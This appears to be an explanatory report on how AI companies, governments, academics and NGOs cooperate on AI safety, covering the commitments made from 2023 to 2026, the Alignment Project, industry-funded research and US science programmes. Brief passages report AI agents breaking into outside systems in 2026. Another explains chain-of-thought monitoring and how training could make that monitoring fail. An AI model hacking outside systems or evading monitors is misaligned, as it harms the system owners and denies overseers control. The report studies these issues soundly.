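# How AI developers, governments, academics and NGOs work together to make AI research and industry serve people

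## Who works together on AI risk, and why

AI companies, academic researchers, governments and non-profit organisations work together to prevent AI from doing harm and to spread its benefits. They do so through arrangements such as joint research funds, outside testing of new models, international scientific reports and public commitments by companies to governments. Most of these arrangements concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Most began in 2023 or later, and few are legally binding.

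### The four parties

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the models, the computing power and most of the knowledge of how the models behave. But they lack credibility as judges of their own products because they have a conflict of interest. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list this conflict among the main difficulties in deciding who should design safety tests.

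Only governments can pass laws, demand documents and block exports, but they are short of knowledge. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the research group GovAI, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that government bodies normally have too few experts and that decision-makers often lack basic facts, such as whether AI currently makes any form of terrorism easier. GovAI exists to fill this gap and so has some interest in describing it as wide, but companies and governments did send it a growing number of requests for advice in 2025.

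Academic groups have expertise, freedom to publish and no product to defend. They also train the people the other parties hire, but few can afford the computing power that frontier research needs. The US National Science Foundation runs a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, to narrow that gap. Google's *How we’re partnering with the industry, governments and civil society* lists computing power and data among the company's contributions to the pilot.

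Civil society organisations are non-profit bodies independent of government and business, such as rights groups, unions, consumer groups and research charities. They can speak for people who neither build nor regulate AI, and they can keep checking whether old promises have been kept. METR, a non-profit that tests models, keeps a public list of the companies that have published safety policies. These organisations have no legal power over companies and no right to enter their premises, so they depend on what companies choose to show them.

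People move between AI developers, governments, academia and NGOs. In 2025, 74 fellows took part in GovAI's three-month programme, and former participants in GovAI's programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). These moves spread scarce expertise, but they also make it harder to tell who is independent of whom.

A company's staff and executives can also disagree about risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Company emails seen by the newspaper show executives calling for faster testing, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). On this account, the people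 inside OpenAI who knew of the danger were not the ones with the power to act. A government that asks a company for its view will usually hear from the executives.

### What counts as human benefit

All four parties say they want AI to benefit humanity, but they don't all mean the same thing by that. Some put preventing catastrophe first, while others give priority to protecting rights, sharing the gains widely or speeding up science. These aims can conflict. Closely monitoring users may stop a weapons project, but it will reduce users' privacy. Releasing a model freely helps poorly funded laboratories, but the developer can never take the model back.

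In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. The public got it on 9 July. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their ability to attack computer systems. A good security argument for such delays is that they give defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool. But they also give the chosen partners a head start over every hospital, small firm and university that was not chosen.

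GovAI's researchers have produced figures on both the risks and the benefits of wide access to AI, but these don't settle how wide access should be. In December 2025, Luca Righetti estimated that if AI gave another 10% of science and engineering graduates the ability to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Eleven reviewers reached similar middle estimates, with high uncertainty. On the benefits, a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work found productivity gains of 34–140% on most tasks. The epidemic estimate depends on a large assumption about what AI would enable, and there is no agreed way to weigh deaths avoided against hours saved. Somebody has to make that judgement, and much of the argument over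 cooperation is about who it should be.

### Three problems that no party can solve alone

Outsiders cannot see inside companies, which limits what they can learn about how companies protect model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on this protection, and 11 received zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean weak security or strong security that the company prefers not to describe, and public documents don't show which.

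Outside testing is the obvious remedy, but developers control testers' access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each firm to judge when that is.

The second difficulty is that safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it. Suppose a company spends heavily on a reliable way to detect deception by a model. If it publishes the method, every competitor can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, the public benefits only through that company's products. Either way, the company has less reason to pay for the work than society as a whole does. Economists call such work a public good, and the usual answer is to share the cost. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did so when they launched the Frontier Model Forum and, with philanthropic partners, pledged over $10 million to an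 AI Safety Fund. That sum is small next to the $30 billion or more that OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking from investors in September 2026.

Finally, competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that holds a model back for six months of tests may lose customers and investors to one that does not, even if both would prefer to move more slowly. Some companies' safety policies reflect this pressure by letting them lower their safeguards in response to a competitor's release. GovAI researchers examined such policies and identified concerns with the practice. If every company has such a clause, they can all lower their safeguards to match those of the least careful company.

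Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disputes that there is a conflict, arguing that safety earns trust and is therefore profitable. That seems right where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, but with frontier models they mostly cannot, for the reason Wang and colleagues ran into. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center takes the opposite view, and told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm.

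### From principles to promises, 2016–2024

The first joint efforts produced forums and principles. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, then brought in academic and civil society members to work on responsible practice. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles, one of which is that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles included no way to check whether signatories were following them.

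In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-made content, report publicly on capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to large social problems. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

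Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 60%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Some of the low scores reflect a poor fit, since companies that mostly do not build models had signed the same commitment to protect model weights. A high score does not show that a company did anything it would not have done anyway. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. Donald Trump's administration later rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally revoked the commitments.

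In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founded the AI Safety Institute to give governments their own evidence about frontier models. After Biden's order, the United States set up a counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By August 2024 the American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

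The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, asked more of companies than the White House had. Sixteen companies signed its commitments at first, and the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later grew. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it would find intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if those steps could not work. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that these risk thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

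China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the governments' later declaration in Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), though the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the company commitments. Governments also backed a scientific report on AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Bengio welcomed the companies' promises but thought formal regulation would have to back them up.

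Twelve of the eventual 20 signatories kept their promise to publish frameworks for severe risk from frontier models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents, but METR did not count them as such frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise, well after the deadline. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already reported in February 2025 that companies were falling short, according to EIN Presswire's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

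Publishing a framework also requires little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low. The researchers say this may be natural in such a young field, but they found the wording too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

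### The turn towards security, and the accord of 2026

The mood changed in early 2025. At the Paris summit in February, China signed the joint declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to. Both countries kept their AI safety institutes but removed "safety" from the names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by June, a change mentioned in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025).

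California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, made part of the Seoul promise law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice has a similar provision. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found now matters more, because a company can comply by following a framework that commits it to very little.

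Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies had loosened other key commitments while their models grew more powerful. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade of nine companies, a C+, and gave no company better than a D+ on "existential safety", the category for the gravest risks. The institute campaigns on those risks, so its choice of categories is not neutral, but that alone is unlikely to explain the low marks.

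By September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that oversees American brokers. On 29 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside evaluation and review by an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it, and Congress remained at an impasse over legislation.

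Deadlines followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. These commitments are more precise than anything in the 2023 ones, and the public will be able to see whether a company has missed a date. Verification has improved less, because each company hires its own auditor, the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated items requires the company to publish the findings.

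### The forms of cooperation

The accord is one form of cooperation among several, and they differ most in who has the final word.

| Form | Who supplies what | Who decides | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research funds | Companies, philanthropists and governments supply money; academics and non-profits do the research | Whoever runs the fund | Only through the grant contract |
| Testing by government institutes | Companies supply access to models; institutes supply testers and knowledge of security threats | Usually the company, on both access and release | Mostly not, though the US government restricted some models in 2026 |
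| Third-party evaluation | Developers supply access and information; evaluators supply methods and an outside view | The developer, "where appropriate" in the words of the Frontier Model Forum | Rarely, beyond the contract between the two |
| Incident reporting | Companies and outside researchers supply the facts; public authorities collect them | Lawmakers where a statute exists, otherwise the company | Yes for some serious incidents in the EU and California |
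| International scientific panels | Academics and other experts write; governments nominate advisers | The chair and the writers | No |
| Summit promises and accords | Companies supply promises; governments supply the occasion and the publicity | Each company | No |
| Codes, standards and laws | Companies supply technical detail; academics and civil society supply criticism; governments supply legal force | Legislators, regulators and standards bodies | Laws do; a code gives companies a way to show that they comply |
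| Collective action by staff | Employees supply inside knowledge and their names | The employees decide whether to act, and management whether to respond | No |

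## Research programmes funded by governments and companies together

Governments, companies and philanthropists fund AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. Universities, non-profit organisations and businesses in any country could apply.

### Who pays and who sets the questions

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders and several philanthropic bodies among the founding backers. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and three other backers joined, and the total rose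 to £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million).

The Alignment Project's single round is large for alignment research but tiny next to company budgets. It is worth roughly three times the technical alignment work that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, supported in 2024, which was about $12 million according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government gave to all non-defence academic AI research, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

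AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two main questions for the research: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. It also lists more specific questions for each discipline, from theory to experiment. Applicants may propose other work that bears on either main question, and AISI suggests looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. Seven outside advisers guide the fund's direction. Most are academics, though AISI lists one as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Company researchers therefore have some influence on the agenda, but AISI decides what goes into it.

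### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, including a description of the problem in at most 500 words. AISI's "research sponsors", who are experts in the field, judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted team then had three or four weeks to improve its plan and budget with a sponsor's help.

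The sponsor had no say after that. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this was meant to keep sponsors from advocating for proposals they had helped to shape. The rule is sensible, and it also meant applicants could speak frankly to their sponsor about weaknesses in their proposals.

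AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* includes a rule that is harder to defend, which is that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could be funded. The dates support this, since AISI had planned to give applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced the grant. But Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and the rule allowed them to score proposals in that round.

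AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

At most 7.5% of applicants received funding, though 59% of shortlisted teams did. The £27 million total averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. OpenAI contributed 21% of the total, enough for about 12 projects of average size.

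These figures are rough. In February the government described the £27 million as "available", while AISI later described it on its website as awarded. If the total includes Amazon's computing credits, the average in cash could be nearer £370,000. Grants could range from £50,000 to £1 million, so a typical project may have received well below the average. The low success rate could reflect many good proposals or many weak ones, and AISI had encouraged people new to the field to apply. OpenAI's 21% share does not measure its influence, which could be nil, or larger than its share if the people running the fund hope it will contribute again.

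The funded projects are probably more varied than a company's own safety programme would be. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which would make a model's behaviour easier to predict. OpenAI itself acknowledges that AI companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research. A public fund should pay for such research, because no single company has much reason to.

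A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language that people can read. Bengio is also one of the fund's seven advisers, whose role is to guide its research focus. AISI had promised to take account of conflicts of interest, and LawZero's proposal may well have been among the best. The fund should still explain how it handled a grant to an adviser's organisation, because it has to reassure people about company influence.

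### What grantees get, and who may publish

Besides money, grantees can receive regular advice from an AISI researcher and computing resources. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after progress reports. A university can cope with the delay more easily than a small non-profit. Nobody may spend the grant on lobbying. Businesses may instead receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. A company that backs the fund could therefore, in principle, use the results without paying. This is less of a drawback than in most fields, because a safety method does little good until the companies building frontier models use it.

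The rules on publication are less reassuring. When asked whether funders would have to approve publications, AISI said restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and advised applicants to clarify any requirements with the funder before sharing results. There are good reasons to withhold some findings, such as a working method for evading a model's safeguards. But researchers need a right to publish, agreed before the work begins, in case they discover something that embarrasses a backer.

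AISI and the government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. AISI later changed the project's website to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants, and gave no reason there. More than 700 applications had failed in the first round, and AISI had told those applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. The change also matters for the winners, because most projects were to last between six and 24 months, and a university can't build a research group on one short grant.

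### A fund without governments, and a partnership without money

The Frontier Model Forum launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with pledges of over $10 million. No government was among its founding contributors. The fund supports independent researchers around the world, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a first round of grants in April 2024, grants on the biological risks of AI in June 2025 and another group of grantees in December 2025.

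Such a fund can start without waiting for a government budget. Its weakness is that the industry body behind it belongs to the companies whose products the researchers study. The biology grants came between two of the Forum's own papers on biological risk, published in May and July 2025. This timing suggests that the fund follows the priorities of the Forum's members, though biological risk may well deserve the money. The fund is less likely than one with a public agenda to support research on questions that the members would rather not raise.

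AISI and Google DeepMind have a research partnership that involves no grants. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed in December, the company gives AISI priority access to its frontier models, exchanges technical information with it and does joint research with it. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, add that DeepMind will also share data and ideas, and that the partners will publish joint reports. They name three research subjects: monitoring how models reason, the effects of AI on people's emotional wellbeing, and the likely effects on jobs, which the partners will study by simulating real work tasks.

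For many safety questions, access to a developer's private models is more useful than a grant, because academics cannot study those models without it. But the arrangement is easy to end. The memorandum runs for 36 months, but it is voluntary, not legally binding, and creates no financial commitments. Under the same memorandum, Google is exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments. The memorandum states that taking part will not help or harm Google in any competition for contracts. Still, the government is now Google's research partner, a tester of its models and a possible customer, so an official who wants one of these relationships to go well has a reason to be less critical of Google in the others.

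Earlier joint work by DeepMind and AISI, with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, produced the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A person or a second model can check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that the model is planning something harmful. The opportunity is fragile because a change in training could make the text unreadable or stop it from reflecting how the model reaches its answer. Competing companies each have a reason to make such a change if it improves performance, so it is useful for them to agree publicly on what they would lose. The Frontier Model Forum published its own brief on the subject in January 2026.

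### Does company money change what researchers find?

In the best-known study of this worry in AI, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for academic research partly to create doubt about the harm from smoking. They went through the public CVs and web pages of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. For each person, they recorded awards and grants from any of 14 companies, then wider financial ties, such as doctoral fellowships, internships or consulting jobs.

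| Faculty | Direct funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known | Direct funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 118 of 267 |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 52 of 135 |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 16 of 49 |

The 97% figure rests on 33 people at four elite universities, and one student internship was enough to count as a tie. Ethics researchers received direct funding at the same rate as AI researchers in general, which suggests that companies were funding AI research broadly and not singling out their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intent to influence academia, but argue that the money has an effect regardless. Their study measured how common the ties were and did not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from unfunded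 ones.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They counted a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. The share of such papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The real share is probably higher, because acknowledgements leave out some funding and may not mention free computing or model access at all.

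Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. That comparison is weaker, because they appear to have divided each group's h5-index (the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by its number of papers, and this ratio tends to be higher for small groups. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded work about 2% more than average, which they describe as "insular", but publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind even more strongly. Overall, company-funded research gets a lot of attention, surely in part because companies pay for widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch.

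Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence even honest researchers, who may adapt their plans to win grants or gradually absorb a company's views through repeated contact. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe another route, "industrial selection", which can change a field even if no scientist falsifies anything or changes their mind. Scientists differ in what they study and which methods they prefer. A company funds those whose approach already suits it and does not interfere in their work. These scientists publish more, win promotion and train students, and over time their approach becomes the normal one.

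Choices of method can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to Meta's internal research on the benefits of its platform for wellbeing, which used a lenient test of statistical significance, a *p*-value below 0.1. (A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) Joint studies with Meta of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. People who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The *p*-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have passed the test used for benefits. Each choice is defensible by itself, and correcting for many comparisons is good practice, but holding evidence of harm to a higher standard than evidence of benefit is a problem.

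Most of this evidence comes from social media, tobacco and medicine, and there is less so far on AI safety. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that corporate AI research concentrates on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and gives less attention to problems after release, such as bias. The Alignment Project has a similar focus, even though a government institute wrote its agenda. It accepts proposals on governance and policy, but both of its core questions are about the behaviour of AI systems, so a study of whether companies exaggerate their safety work would struggle to qualify. This focus is reasonable for an alignment fund, but other funders have to pay for research on the companies themselves.

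### The pull of company jobs

Companies also change academic research by hiring its researchers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in US employment records over two decades. By 2019, 68% worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that had grown fivefold since 2001. The average Alignment Project grant, around $600,000 for a whole project, is less than half of what one of these scientists gains in a year by working in industry.

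Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their later papers tended to be less original and less influential. Their data covered 143,000 researchers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature survey. The researchers may be as inventive as before, since a company may keep its most original work secret. The public still loses about as much, because outsiders can't check or build on unpublished work.

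Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, also found a large shift of researchers towards top technology firms, using data on 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020. But according to the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field cited in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, the recent increase in new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into academic jobs. This is an encouraging sign, but it concerns people at the start of their careers, and the firms have mostly hired established researchers.

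### How well the safeguards work

Disclosure is the most common safeguard and one of the weakest. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found identifiable industry ties in 20% of the papers it examined, and further ties that researchers had failed to disclose. Even complete disclosure only tells readers that a conflict exists. Peer review can catch bad studies but can't show which studies were never funded. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that medical researchers already had peer review when tobacco companies were funding research, and did not regard it as a solution to industry influence.

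Pooling money and separating selection from the funders does more to prevent industrial selection. A company has little opportunity for such selection when it supplies a fifth of a fund and an independent panel has already assessed the proposals. In this respect the Alignment Project is clearly better designed than a direct grant from a company to a professor. It would be better still if it dropped the rule that lets each funder score proposals by its own criteria and guaranteed grantees the right to publish, with narrow exceptions for dangerous information.

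Abdalla and Abdalla want to go further and cut most financial ties between companies and academics, an approach they call sequestration. Governments could end academics' dependence on company money if they were willing to replace it. Dependence on companies for access to their systems is harder to end, because critical work on a private system requires the owner's permission, and a researcher who needs permission has a conflict of interest even without being paid. Abdalla and Abdalla propose a law that would force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. The DeepMind memorandum gives AISI some of that access, but only for as long as Google agrees, and it gives academics outside the partnership no right to examine the models.

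## Rules and programmes for AI-assisted science

The Alignment Project pays for research on AI itself. Governments spend far more on research that uses AI as a tool, in fields such as energy, medicine and materials, and they rely on companies for many of the models and much of the computing power. The United States runs two large programmes of this kind. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing power to study questions they choose, while the government sets the questions for the Genesis Mission.

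### Lending computers to universities

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies offer computing time, data and models. Researchers apply to use them, and the agencies that run the pilot decide which requests to grant. NSF says more than 25 private-sector partners contribute, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. Universities normally keep the rights to what their researchers produce with borrowed computing time.

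By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects. That shows demand, but it is weak evidence of how much the science improved. NSF claims only that some of the work might have been difficult or impossible without the pilot, which seems fair.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is making the resource permanent. It awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The centre will manage the website for researchers, train its users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. Its budget of $7 million a year can't buy much frontier computing, so NAIRR will still depend on what agencies and companies choose to lend. A company that lends a model can also set the terms of use. These could matter a lot to someone who wants to publish on the model's failures, though a botanist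 who wants help sorting images will hardly notice them.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump founded the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy leads it because its 17 national laboratories have supercomputers and decades of scientific data.

The White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges. The president's science adviser then reviewed the list and worked with other agencies to expand it. The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in February 2026, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), and there are now 33. The order gives companies, universities and non-profits no formal role in choosing them. It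 directs the secretary to arrange partnerships so that they "maximize public benefit", but doesn't define the term.

Companies contribute through a consortium. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from the consortium's members, including computing, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. The members then were 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic bodies, plus the government's own laboratories and nuclear sites. By November about 70 organisations were taking part and industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion, according to Wilkinson's (2026) *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Much of this is computing and model access, which probably costs the companies less than the stated value. They may also gain customers, since a laboratory that builds its methods around a donated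 model has a reason to pay for it later.

The department chooses the projects. In March 2026 it offered $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October it had 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). If each submission was a separate proposal, about one in 17 succeeded.

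The largest grants are very large by the standards of AI safety research. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each. Three average awards would cost more than the entire Alignment Project. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its fusion device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size, to train models that could help engineer hardier crops. The University of Washington will build tools for designing enzymes.

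After one year the department has mostly delivered resources for research rather than results. It has started the projects and brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The scientists are not to blame, since most had known about their awards for only four months. The executive order requires an annual report on, among other things, "measurable scientific advances", with the first due by 24 November 2026. The fact sheet the department issued that day leads with projects, institutions, donated computing and the supercomputer, which are all inputs. The department will need a way to measure scientific productivity before anyone can tell whether that productivity has doubled.

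It is also unclear how much of the money is new. IFP, a think tank, found in mid-2026 that most of the funding came from the department's regular budget, including money for work its Office of Science already supported. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Relabelling existing AI work would take nothing from other scientists, but if the regular budget stays flat, any real growth in Genesis has to come from cuts to something else.

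Congress could resolve this with new money, but both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil told Wilkinson that funding limits the mission's impact. Company donations can only partly make up for limited funding, because computing credits can't be used to pay salaries.

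### Who owns the results

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) sets out the terms offered to Genesis teams. An awardee may keep its inventions, while the government receives a free and permanent licence to use them, including to build scientific AI models. Awardees must manufacture the resulting products mainly in the United States unless they can show that this is not commercially feasible, and those that break this rule can lose their patents. The government can make an owner license an invention to others if the owner leaves it unused or fails to meet a health or safety need.

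The data terms, which come in two versions, matter more to other scientists than the patents. Under the open version, the government gets unlimited rights to all the data it receives and encourages awardees to publish. The proprietary version lets an awardee keep its curated data and trained models confidential for a number of years set by the department. During that time, the government may use them but outside researchers can't.

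A good argument for the proprietary version is that companies with valuable data might otherwise stay away. But a model built partly with public money could be obsolete by the time the public sees it. The department could reduce this risk by keeping the confidential period short and publishing which terms apply to each project.

Both versions treat the public as the American public. Foreign organisations cannot take part without a waiver, whereas the Alignment Project accepted applicants from any country. Under the proprietary terms, an awardee also needs the department's permission to share unpublished results with foreign-controlled organisations during the project and for two years afterwards. An awardee may still release its work free to everyone.

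### Protein design and DNA orders

The enzyme project at the University of Washington belongs to the field of AI protein design, where software that designs a protein to neutralise a virus could also, in principle, help someone design a toxin. In March 2024 more than 90 scientists in the field published a set of voluntary commitments, after discussions that began at a meeting hosted by the same university. They promised to do research for the benefit of society, to examine the risks of their AI systems, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but they did not promise to withhold their software.

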